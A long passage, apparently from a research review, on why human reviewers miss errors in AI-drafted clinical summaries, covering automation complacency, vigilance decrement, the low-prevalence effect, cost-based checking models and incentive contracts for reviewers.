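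The same experiment tested whether having seen the aid fail helps people notice later failures. All the students heard that the aid could make mistakes, but only half saw it miss two faults in training. When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 80% of those who had only heard the warning failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen it fail. At the second miss, the figures were 22% and 18%, so the first group had learned from a single failure. Each group had only about ten students, but the initial difference was large.

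Students who had seen the aid miss faults watched the system more closely between alarms, but they did not check the aid's diagnoses any more thoroughly and followed the wrong diagnosis about as often as the other students. In an earlier experiment by Manzey's team, seeing wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more but did not make them look harder for missed faults. If clinicians also become more careful only about the kind of error they have seen, a doctor who has found a fabricated appointment in a summary may start to look up appointments but still not look for missing scan results.

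### Experts, practice and trust

Most of these participants were students or other volunteers with a few hours' training, but Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not cure it. Merritt and colleagues cite three studies, from 1998 to 2005, that found it in experienced operators.

Experience could even make complacency worse, as the argument about chart summaries implies and as happened in Bailey and Scerbo's studies. But the participants in those studies came back for only three sessions, while a doctor may use the same summarizer for years.

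Trust seems to be part of the explanation. In the same studies, people trusted the system more and monitored it less well when it was more reliable. Bailey also found that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and more frequent use of it, were worse at monitoring overall. These are correlations, so reducing trust might not improve monitoring, since a doctor with a full ward may distrust a summary and still have no time to open the chart.

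### Is complacency a useful idea?

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators divide their attention between instruments, objected that a missed fault in these experiments does not prove that the operator looked too seldom. A person with several things to watch cannot watch each one all the time, and it makes sense to look least often at whatever rarely goes wrong. Even an ideal observer would miss some faults. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that one can call somebody complacent only by comparing how often they looked with how often they should have looked.

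In the 1993 experiment, each fault lasted ten seconds. A participant who glanced at the gauges at regular intervals, and always noticed a fault that was there, would catch a third of the faults by glancing every 30 seconds and about 83% by glancing every 12 seconds. The constant and variable groups achieved almost exactly these rates. We can't tell from the detection rates alone which habit was better, because more frequent glances also take attention away from the target and the fuel.

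There are some good replies to Moray. If the constant group had gained by neglecting the gauges, it should have done better than the variable group on the other two tasks, but the 1992 report found no significant difference. The variable group also caught more than twice as many faults. With so few participants, the study could have missed a slightly worse performance by the variable group on the other tasks, but the constant group does seem to have checked the gauges less than it should have.

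In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson tried to calculate the most efficient way to divide attention in a flight simulation of this kind. In their model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, contrary to Moray's suggestion that people should check reliable machines less often. When they applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with constant and highly reliable automation had used an inefficient strategy, as the complacency account predicts, but had become more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that this improvement did not fit complacency, which should get worse as people grow used to the machine. Perhaps these people were still learning how to manage three tasks at once.

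Bahner and colleagues used a simpler standard, the readings a person needs to confirm a diagnosis, and their students clearly fell short of it. But Moray could reply that nobody should confirm every diagnosis from an aid that has been right a dozen times in a row if each check takes time from something else. Whether a check is worth making depends on how much time it takes and how much harm it could prevent, which is a question about incentives as much as attention.

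Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, researchers on accidents and human error, made a more basic criticism in *Human factors and folk models* (2004). They call complacency a folk model, a common-sense label that passes for a scientific explanation. They say that it replaces one vague word with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts, that no evidence could prove it wrong, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant for.

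Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, argues that complacency is a circular explanation. Investigators decide that a crew was complacent because it lost track of the situation, then explain that it lost track because it was complacent. He also objects that such words end up in court. He imagines a lawyer asking a doctor whether they knew that a combination of drugs had harmed the patient 18 years earlier, in another state. With hindsight, anyone can point to the one fact that mattered. A doctor who signed a chart summary that left out such a fact would be in much the same position. Moray and Inagaki, quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, had likewise written that so-called complacent behavior may be the fault of a badly designed system.

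The charge of circularity holds for many accident reports, where the only evidence of complacency is the accident. It is weaker against the best experiments. Bahner and colleagues measured how thoroughly each student checked while the aid was still working, and the students who later followed its wrong diagnosis had checked less thoroughly. But the measurements did not distinguish students who noticed the first fault the aid missed from those who did not. The idea can also be tested. Thackray and Touchstone predicted that people with a computer aid would catch fewer conflicts, and the prediction failed.

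The objection about blame is harder to answer. Dekker and Hollnagel themselves propose that researchers spend less effort inferring states of mind and more describing what people do, which seems right for hospitals. A hospital can measure how often clinicians open the chart before they sign, and what share of known errors they correct, without deciding whether anyone was complacent. If doctors correct a smaller share of errors when they have more patients, the number of patients is a more useful explanation than the doctors' attitude.

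### From gauges to a page of text

A clinician who signs chart summaries usually works under both conditions in which people monitored badly in 1993. They have other tasks, which tend to be more urgent than a draft that already looks finished, and the summarizer's reliability seems steady because the same model follows the same instructions every day until the next update. Its error rate probably varies between patients, since there is more to leave out of a summary of a three-week stay than an overnight one, but a clinician who doesn't notice the omissions won't notice the variation either.

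Clinicians receive mixed instructions. Hospital policy makes the signer responsible for the text, much as Thackray and Touchstone told their students that they were the backup. But a hospital that buys a summarizer to save time, then fills that time with more patients, is in practice giving them the 1993 instruction to concentrate on something else.

A page of text differs from a gauge in two ways that should help the clinician. A gauge fault vanished after ten seconds, while an error in a draft stays until someone corrects it. Participants could also ignore the gauges completely, but a clinician who reads the draft has to take in at least some of its meaning, and may notice an error such as the reversed metoprolol doses without deliberately checking.

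This helps only with errors that are visible in the draft. To find the others, a clinician has to check the chart, however carefully they read the draft. For these errors, the draft is more like the green light in the 1993 experiment, which stayed on whether or not the software had missed a fault, and the chart is more like the gauges. Comparing a summary with a long chart is demanding work, the kind at which Bailey and Scerbo's participants did worst.

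Clinicians also get less feedback than Bahner's students did. After one missed fault, the students became much better at noticing others, but they could see the spacecraft's readings go out of range. When a summary leaves out a nodule, the doctor who signed it may never find out. Feedback may not be enough anyway. The constant group in the 1993 study had at least two chances to see the software fail every ten minutes and still missed two thirds of its failures.

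### A busy doctor and a full-time reviewer

An example with invented but plausible figures shows why competing tasks matter. A hospitalist, a doctor who looks after patients on the wards, has 18 patients and a ten-hour shift, which leaves about 33 minutes per patient for rounds, orders, phone calls, families and notes. Four of the patients are going home, and a model has drafted their discharge summaries. Reading a draft takes one minute, and comparing it with the chart takes 12. Fully checking all four would take 48 minutes instead of four, and the extra 44 minutes are more than the time available for one patient. Someone will complain within the hour if the hospitalist neglects a patient or a phone call, but nobody will complain that day about an unchecked summary.

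Suppose the hospital employs a reviewer whose only job is to compare drafts with charts. At 12 minutes each, the reviewer checks 40 drafts in an eight-hour day. If one draft in ten contains an error, the reviewer gets four faulty drafts a day, while the hospitalist gets one every two or three shifts. If a better model reduces errors to one draft in 100, the reviewer still gets a faulty draft every two or three days, but the hospitalist gets one only every 25 shifts.

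The experiments suggest that the hospitalist is much more likely than the reviewer to become complacent. The reviewer resembles the people who only had to watch the gauges, and they detected nearly every failure. Long hours and rare errors could still make the reviewer miss errors for reasons other than complacency.

But the hospitalist may already know what the summary should say, unlike the reviewer or the participants in these experiments. The experiments give most reason to worry about the colleague who takes over the ward on the fourth day. That doctor has no memory of the scan and has four drafts to sign while caring for 18 patients.

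## Vigilance decrement and the missing of rare targets

A reviewer whose only job is to compare drafts with charts has no competing tasks, but may still miss errors for two other reasons. People tend to detect less the longer they keep watch (the vigilance decrement), and they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). Clinical writers often merge the two, but only the prevalence effect depends directly on the summarizer's accuracy. The argument's third premise is based on this effect.

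### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth observed that radar operators detected less over long periods of monitoring, according to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*. In his best-known test, people watched a clock-like pointer that moved in steps and had to report its occasional double steps. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace laboratory research on the subject to his 1948 paper. In the clock test, detection had clearly declined after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

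Suppose a reviewer checking drafts from the same model catches 70% of errors at 9 a.m. and 55% at noon. This is a vigilance decrement, and a break should help. If the reviewer instead catches 70% at 9 a.m. in January and 55% at 9 a.m. in June, after the hospital has installed a better model, the reviewer is missing more errors because they have become rare. Biro and Salvador use the same term for this decline, but a hospital that took the term literally might schedule more breaks, which would do little to help.

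Rarity affects the decrement a little. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was larger than the others. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. People became more reluctant to report a target as the session went on, and Klein and Feltmate note that this change was greater when targets were rarer. Because a more accurate summarizer makes fewer errors, it could slightly worsen people's checking near the end of a long session.

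But the classic decrement may not matter much for text. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* emphasizes that Mackworth's double steps were over in a moment, while a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Errors in a draft also stay in view, and Donald Broadbent, one of the field's main theorists, concluded that detection of such signals does not decline over time. Most clinicians also spend a minute or two on a summary, not half an hour.

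### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists usually analyze both effects with signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for missing a target. Suppose that each statement in a draft arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong statements arouse more on average than correct ones, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, describes how much suspicion the reviewer needs before flagging a statement. If H is the share of wrong statements that the reviewer flags, and F is the share of correct statements that they flag by mistake, then

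d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A positive c means that the reviewer is reluctant to flag anything.

A reviewer who flags 84% of wrong statements and 16% of correct ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of zero. If the same reviewer becomes more reluctant and flags only 50% of wrong statements, false alarms drop to about 2%. Misses have tripled, but the reviewer is just as good at telling wrong statements from correct ones. If sensitivity had fallen instead, misses could have risen without any drop in false alarms.

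Some reluctance to flag statements makes sense when errors are rare. With a d′ of 2, a reviewer who only wanted to make as few mistakes as possible, counting false alarms and misses equally, would flag 62% of wrong statements if one statement in five was wrong, but 17% if one in 50 was. A hospital would mind a missed dose error far more than an unnecessary look at the chart, so it would want its reviewers to flag much more than this at both error rates. The best criterion would still become stricter as errors became rarer.

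People can also miss a target because they stop searching too soon. A reviewer might read the notes from the day of discharge and never open the scan report from day 2. Researchers use the term "quitting threshold" for the point at which a person stops searching.

A catch rate alone can't distinguish these explanations. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes this point about vigilance research, where many tasks produce too few false alarms to calculate sensitivity reliably. A hospital has the same problem unless it also counts how often reviewers change correct statements.

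### Disputes over the decrement

Researchers have disagreed about the cause of the vigilance decrement since 1963. That year Broadbent and Gregory attributed it to a stricter criterion for reporting a target, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. In the late 1970s Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly, at intervals of 2.5 seconds or less, and people have to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity declined in most of them, including many that did not fit Parasuraman's description.

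Thomson and colleagues later argued that many of these declines in sensitivity are an illusion. People in vigilance tasks raise hardly any false alarms. If they adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a target, their detections fall but their false alarms have almost no room to fall, and the formula for sensitivity then shows a false decline. Thomson's team had people watch a series of words for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, they added some animals without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets. When they calculated sensitivity using only these words and the targets, it no longer declined, but the criterion still became stricter.

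Fraulini and colleagues replied that this critique had serious theoretical and methodological problems. Other researchers have since pointed to lapses, short periods when people stop responding. One analysis found evidence of lapses, a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity, but another team applied the same method to a larger data set and found lapses rather than a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate conclude that no single explanation will cover every case and that it would be wrong to rule out lost sensitivity. For a reviewer who spends 12 minutes on each draft, lapses and a stricter criterion seem more likely than the loss of sensitivity that Parasuraman described, which needs a much faster pace.

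### Missing what is rare

In the best-known experiment on rare targets, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see, for as long as they liked. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff (2007), whose *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* challenges the usual interpretation. Wolfe's team suggested that each correct "nothing there" leads people to stop searching a little sooner, until they stop before they would normally have found the target.

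Many experiments have found the same effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one, a difference of 1.8 standard deviations between conditions. This shift did not differ significantly for professionals such as radiologists and security officers. Sensitivity did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that some weak results went unpublished. The team could also obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. The average may therefore be too high, but the direction of the effect seems secure.

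The effect was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. In a search for rare targets, nearly all of this feedback confirms that nothing was there. Clinicians seldom get such feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate what happens in hospitals. The opposite effect can occur when people sort items into categories without feedback. Levari and colleagues found in 2018 that as members of a category became rarer, people widened the category to include more borderline items. Clinicians with very good drafts might similarly start to correct trivial wording they would once have ignored, which would keep the number of edits up without making serious errors easier to find.

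The largest data set comes from a phone game in which players search X-ray images of luggage for forbidden items. Mitroff and Biggs (2013), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, found that detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency (adjusted R² = 0.92). The data covered about 200 million trials, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Of the 78 forbidden items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players detected these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

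The players had nothing at stake, but the result adds to the laboratory work by showing that players adjusted to how often each kind of item appeared, not just to how often there was anything to find. A clinician who regularly corrects wrong dates in summaries may therefore be no better prepared for a kind of error that turns up once a year.

### Fifty cancers in a working clinic

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect on experts at work. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service. The cases carried fictitious names, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing that a case had been inserted. The researchers added the cases slowly enough that the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months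 later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where the share with cancer was 50%.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. So the cancers were visible, although some were difficult to detect.

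False positives were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, which was not a statistically significant difference. By the formulas above, c moved from about −0.3 in the laboratory to 0.2 in the clinic, the expected shift toward "nothing there". But d′ also fell, from about 1.8 to 1.4. A stricter criterion alone would have cut false positives to about 10%. With only 50 cancers and 50 normal cases, the apparent loss of sensitivity could easily be due to chance.

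Some of the 18-point gap could also reflect the setting rather than rarity. The laboratory readers knew that they were in a study, and they may have had fewer interruptions. But Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the radiologists believed that the patients were real. They also explain that a cleaner comparison is impossible because radiologists would notice at once if half their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory session with a realistic share of cancers would need thousands of normal cases. The experiment is still the most relevant one for hospitals.

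### Hasty answers and wandering minds

Fleck and Mitroff argued that many misses in these experiments are slips of the hand. After hundreds of images without a target, people press the "absent" key almost automatically and realize a moment later that they saw something. To test this, the researchers asked 20 people to look for tools among pictures of toys, birds, clothes and food. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

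People who could not correct their answers missed 10% of the tools when half the images had one, 19% when one in ten did, and 31% when one in 50 did. For people who could, the figures were 4%, 10% and 10%, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity does not affect errors when people can correct their answers. They also doubted that their results applied to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while the participants took less than three seconds per image.

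With only ten people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a real rise from 4% to 10%. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 that people who can correct themselves still often miss some types of rare target. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that making people wait before they answer does not eliminate the effect either. Eye-tracking studies have also found that people often miss rare targets because they never look at them, which a correction key can't fix.

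Clinicians can reread a draft before they sign it, so slips of the hand probably explain few of the errors they miss. Only the part of the effect that remains after correction could apply to them.

A newer explanation links misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to look for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of trials for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the trials, the researchers asked people whether they had been thinking about the task. Once the researchers accounted for these answers, knowing how rare the target was did little to help them predict misses. They do not conclude that mind wandering explains the whole effect, because their evidence was mixed and that conclusion would contradict two decades of research.

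Another reason for caution is that finding the T may have affected people's reports of mind wandering. Nobody could know in advance whether a trial would contain a T, so people's minds should have wandered equally in trials with and without one. But the group with rare targets clearly reported more mind wandering only in trials that had a T. Perhaps people who had just found it were more likely to say that they had been concentrating.

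### How steeply detection falls

If detection follows the logarithm of frequency, the results can be compared by how much it falls each time targets become ten times rarer.

| | Share of images with a target | Share of targets missed | Fall in detection per tenfold drop in frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner | 50% to 1% | 7% to 30% | 14 points |
| Fleck and Mitroff, without corrections | 50% to 2% | 10% to 31% | 15 points |
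| Evans and colleagues | 50% to about 1% | 12% to 30% | 11 points |

These slopes are about half as steep as the 30 points in the earlier illustration of the escape formula. If detection falls by 15 points per tenfold drop in error frequency, a better model lets more errors escape only while reviewers catch more than about 93% of errors. The phone game suggests a steeper drop for very rare items. If its common items were on average 20 times as frequent as its ultra-rare ones, detection fell by 50 points per tenfold drop, which would lower the threshold to about 78%. Both thresholds are far above the catch rates of a quarter to a third mentioned earlier. The prevalence effect is therefore good evidence that reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors, but poor evidence that more errors would reach the record.

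### When many people share the bias

Adding reviewers may not help if rarity makes all of them reluctant to report a target. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which students judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancerous "blast" cells. When 10% of the images showed blasts, individual students missed 51% of the blasts. The majority vote of seven students missed even more, because each student was slightly more likely to miss a blast than to identify it.

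The same researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a platform where users compete for prizes by labeling medical images. Blasts always made up 20% of the images that needed labels. Another set of images, a third of the total, had known answers, and people received feedback on these. The researchers varied the share of blasts in this set. When that share was also 20%, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts in the unlabeled images. When it was 50%, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

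Some participants gave a probability instead of a yes or no. For these people the researchers tested a correction,

ln[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α ln[p / (1 − p)] + β,

where p is the probability that a person or group gave, f(p) is the corrected probability, and α and β come from the images with known answers. Correcting each person's answers separately made things worse when feedback was unbalanced, with misses of nearly 60%. But when the researchers averaged nine people's corrected answers and then corrected the average as well, misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms of about 3%. A simple vote by nine people missed 28%.

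The remedy worked because the group's answers, though too low, still contained information about which cells were blasts. It would be hard to copy in a hospital, where one clinician signs each summary and does not give a probability that it is wrong. Blasts were also not very rare, at a rate of 20%. The voting result is more directly useful, since a second reviewer who shares the first's reluctance may approve the same errors.

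### Is checking a summary a search of this kind?

A clinician checking a draft is more like a radiologist than like one of Mackworth's volunteers, because the material stays in view and the reader decides when to stop. But the evidence for text is indirect. The comparisons Caruso and colleagues combined used medical images, luggage, objects, shapes and letters, but none used prose. Their search terms covered visual search and target detection, so they could easily have missed studies of proofreading or fact-checking.

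Papesh and colleagues studied a task that is closer to checking a summary. They asked people to decide whether two photographs showed the same unfamiliar person, which means looking for a mismatch between two things, as a clinician does when comparing a draft with a chart. People missed more mismatches when mismatches were rare, but only if they received feedback on their answers. If checking summaries works the same way, the prevalence effect could be weak for clinicians who never find out what they missed.

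It is also unclear whether the frequency that matters is errors per draft or errors per statement. Suppose each draft contains 20 statements and one draft in five has a single error. A reviewer who judges whole drafts faces an error rate of 20%, which is not rare by laboratory standards. If the reviewer instead checks each statement against the chart, the rate is 1%, as rare as the targets that people missed 30% of the time in the 2005 experiment. If a better model reduces errors to one draft in 50, these rates fall to 2% and 0.1%.

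Reviewers also don't know in advance what an error will look like. In *How did I miss that?*, a laboratory study modeled on the search for unexpected findings in radiology, people looked for specific objects and for anything in certain categories. When the category targets were less common, people missed 37.5% of them and 5% of the specific ones. When both were equally common, they missed 23% and 9%. Errors in a summary are a far broader category than any in that experiment, so rare errors in a draft might be harder to find than rare objects in an image.

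Omissions fit the model of rare-target search least well, because a missing fact has no location in the draft. A reviewer who reads only the summary of the woman with pneumonia is equally likely to flag a missing lung nodule whether or not she has one, so their sensitivity to this error is zero. A looser criterion for flagging errors would not help them tell the two cases apart, and the rarity of omissions can't make them any worse at it.

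Rarity matters only once the reviewer opens the chart, looks for important facts and checks that each one is in the draft. Nearly all of them will be, and each match may make it more tempting to stop. Even if omissions are common overall, a missing lung nodule is rare, and the phone game suggests that people adjust to how often they see each kind of target. A reviewer who has confirmed the antibiotics, the metoprolol and the discharge date may well sign before reaching the scan report from day 2.

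## When checking stops being worth the reviewer's effort

A reviewer who signs before reaching the scan report from day 2 may still be paying attention. Comparing a draft with the chart takes time, and the comparison finds fewer errors as drafts become more accurate. At some error rate, even a careful and well-informed reviewer would do better to spend the time on something else. Checking less for this reason would lower the catch rate even if the reviewer were not bored and had no difficulty seeing rare errors, and it would not always be a mistake.

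### How long a calibrated reviewer checks

Moray argued that an ideal observer looks least often at whatever rarely goes wrong. In October 2026, Lijo, an independent researcher, used Bernard Koopman's 1946 theory of search to derive a formula for a similar idea.

Suppose that a share q of drafts contain an error (q is the error rate), and that no draft has more than one that matters. A reviewer takes κ minutes on average to find an error that is there. As long as they have not found it, they are always equally likely to find it in the next minute. Their chance of finding it within V minutes is then

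1 − exp(−V/κ).

If κ is 5, the reviewer finds 63% of errors within 5 minutes, 86% within 10 and 95% within 15, so each extra minute catches fewer errors than the one before.

An error that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair. One that they miss costs c minutes later on, for whoever has to deal with it. The expected total cost of checking for V minutes is

V + qR[1 − exp(−V/κ)] + qc·exp(−V/κ).

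The reviewer should continue until another minute of checking saves less than a minute elsewhere. Setting the derivative to zero gives

exp(−V/κ) = κ / [q(c − R)].

The left-hand side is the share of errors that the reviewer misses. If q† stands for κ/(c − R), that share is q†/q, and the best checking time is

V = κ ln(q/q†).

The escape rate is the error rate, q, times the share of errors the reviewer misses, q†/q. This equals q†, so it doesn't depend on the error rate. As long as the error rate is above q†, a better model saves the reviewer time, but the same number of errors get through. Below q†, even the first minute of checking isn't worth the effort, so the reviewer stops checking and every error escapes.

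### A summary that takes five minutes to search

Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so a missed error takes ten hours to sort out. For a chart summary, that time might go to phone calls, a repeated test and an extra visit. With these values, q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

The table compares a calibrated reviewer with one who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are.

| Error rate | Calibrated: minutes per draft | Calibrated: catch rate | Calibrated: escapes per 1,000 drafts | Over-trusting: minutes per draft | Over-trusting: escapes per 1,000 drafts |
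| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 15.8 | 96% | 8.5 | 4.3 | 85 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 8.5 | 0.8 | 85 |
| 5% | 8.9 | 83% | 8.5 | 0 | 50 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 8.5 | 0 | 20 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 8.5 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The calibrated reviewer's catch rate falls from 96% to 15% as the error rate falls from 20% to 1%. No more errors reach the record than before, and the reviewer saves 15 minutes per draft. A hospital that measured only the catch rate would wrongly conclude that this reviewer had become careless.

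At an error rate of 20%, an over-trusting reviewer saves about 12 minutes per draft, including time not spent on repairs, but the extra errors they leave in take up about 46 minutes of other people's time, a net loss of 33.5 minutes. The opposite mistake, overestimating the error rate tenfold, wastes only 7 minutes. A reviewer who is unsure about the error rate should therefore lean toward suspicion.

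A more accurate model does not by itself increase escapes for either reviewer, but escapes do increase if the improvement causes over-trust. Suppose a hospital replaces a model that has a 20% error rate with one that has a 5% error rate. If the improvement leads a previously calibrated reviewer to assume an error rate of 0.5%, escapes rise from 8.5 to 50 per 1,000 drafts.

### What survives under other assumptions

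Whether the escape rate stays constant depends on the detection curve. Lijo also tried curves on which an error becomes steadily easier or steadily harder to find as the search continues. With these curves, checking time no longer follows the logarithm of the error rate, and the escape rate changes as the model improves. The escape rate also changes if the reviewer stops at the first error found instead of reading the whole draft. In that case, 0.60% of drafts leave review with an error when the error rate is 30%, and 0.84% when it is 2%, so slightly more drafts with errors get through when the model is better. Whatever the detection curve, over-trust never leads to more checking or fewer escapes.

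A single value of κ is also too simple for chart summaries. A reviewer might need two minutes on average to find a wrong dose, because there is a statement to look up, but 12 minutes to find an omission. With the same costs, q† is 0.34% for the wrong dose and 2% for the omission. A sensible reviewer would therefore stop looking for omissions while they were still fairly common but keep checking doses.

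Lijo's one experiment tested AI reviewers, not people. A language model checked financial briefs drafted by another model, some of which contained one planted wrong figure. The reviewer could look up all the original figures in nine lookups. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours. When the error rate was 30% and the reviewer knew it, no wrong figure got through. When the reviewer was told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Adding a warning to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference.

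That fits the prediction about over-trust, but the reviewer did not adjust its effort gradually, as the formula requires. In a related test with accurate error rates, 96% of its reviews involved either no lookups or all nine. It was also given prices to calculate with, while clinicians have to judge for themselves whether a check is worth the effort. The reviewer corrected the wrong figure all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed the error. People are less dependable. Some of Bahner's students looked at all the evidence against a wrong diagnosis and still accepted the diagnosis.

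### The contracting paradox

Lijo's calibrated reviewer gives everyone's time equal weight. An employee might not, and an employer usually can't see how hard the employee is checking. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon analyze this problem in *The human-AI contracting paradox*, the 2025 working paper behind the Knowledge at Wharton article.

Suppose a hospital pays a bonus for each summary that is correct after review. Checking takes 12 minutes and catches 90% of errors. If 10% of drafts contain an error, checking raises the reviewer's chance of the bonus by 9 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 133 minutes' pay (12/0.09) to make checking worthwhile. If 1% of drafts contain an error, it must be at least 1,333 minutes' pay, or about 22 hours. The hospital would pay this on nearly every summary, because nearly all of them would be correct without checking.

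Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy and workers are indifferent to risk, the expected pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as one divided by the error rate. Other schemes, such as a bonus for an error-free batch, might slow this growth. But as long as pay depends only on whether the final work is correct, the pay needed still rises without limit as the error rate approaches zero. They avoid the problem by paying people to catch seeded errors, whose frequency the employer controls.

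According to Knowledge at Wharton, a rational employer might delay using the AI, rely on it alone and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) had similarly concluded that an employer who needs human effort may invest less in making the AI reliable.

Cachon also suggests, in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, that it is better for people to learn where the AI is reliable and where it isn't. Lijo's formula gives an idea of the benefit. If every draft has a 5% chance of an error, the calibrated reviewer spends 8.9 minutes on each. Suppose instead that half the drafts, perhaps those for long stays, have a 9.5% chance and the rest 0.5%, and that the reviewer knows which are which. They spend 12 minutes on each risky draft and none on the others. The average falls to 6 minutes,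 and errors that escape review fall from 8.5 to 6.7 per 1,000 drafts.

The paradox depends on how the employer pays. If the hospital paid for each genuine correction instead of each correct summary, the bonus would still have to grow as errors became rarer, but the hospital would pay it less often, so the cost would stay at about 12 minutes of pay per draft. However, at a 1% error rate a single correction would earn 22 hours' pay, giving reviewers a strong incentive to argue that a trivial edit was a correction. Yin and colleagues also assume that pay cannot fall below zero, which rules out penalties larger than a worker's wages, such as those a malpractice suit can impose.

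### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested how AI quality affects human effort. In the paper's formal model, a person either makes a fixed effort to investigate and is certain to decide correctly, or follows the machine. Suppose investigating is worthwhile only if the machine has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the machine has an 85% chance of being right, the person investigates and makes no mistakes. If a better machine has a 95% chance of being right, the person accepts its answer and is wrong 5% of the time. The person in this model is an extreme case of the excellent reviewer described earlier.

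Each of the 181 recruiters in the experiment received 44 applications for a software job and had to decide whether each candidate's mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each decision had a correct answer. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. One group had no AI. The others had AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and their instructions included the figure. The first 12 applications were for practice, so the results cover the remaining 32, for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

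| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | 99% AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recruiters followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Recruiters' decisions correct | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent 50% longer on each application than those with the 85% AI (a highly significant difference). But recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the weaker AI seems to have increased effort rather than the better AI reducing it. The number of sections recruiters opened in each application did not differ significantly between the two AI groups.

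The evidence on accuracy is weak. The one-point difference between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be chance (p = 0.5). On a second measure, which also gave credit for justified confidence, the group with the weaker AI did better (p between 0.05 and 0.06). HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", which is too strong for the accuracy result, but it notes that Dell'Acqua does not recommend simply deploying worse AI.

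Collins (2024) makes the more basic criticism in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the better AI would have been more accurate if they had always followed it. The AI alone was right 85% of the time, while the recruiters using it were right 74% of the time. The published averages imply that they overrode about half of its wrong recommendations but also about a fifth of its correct ones, which were far more numerous. The recruiters with the weaker AI were about as accurate as that AI alone, so their extra effort did not improve on its results.

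Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two systems differed in wording as well as in the percentage. One system had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Recruiters may have reacted to the wording. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

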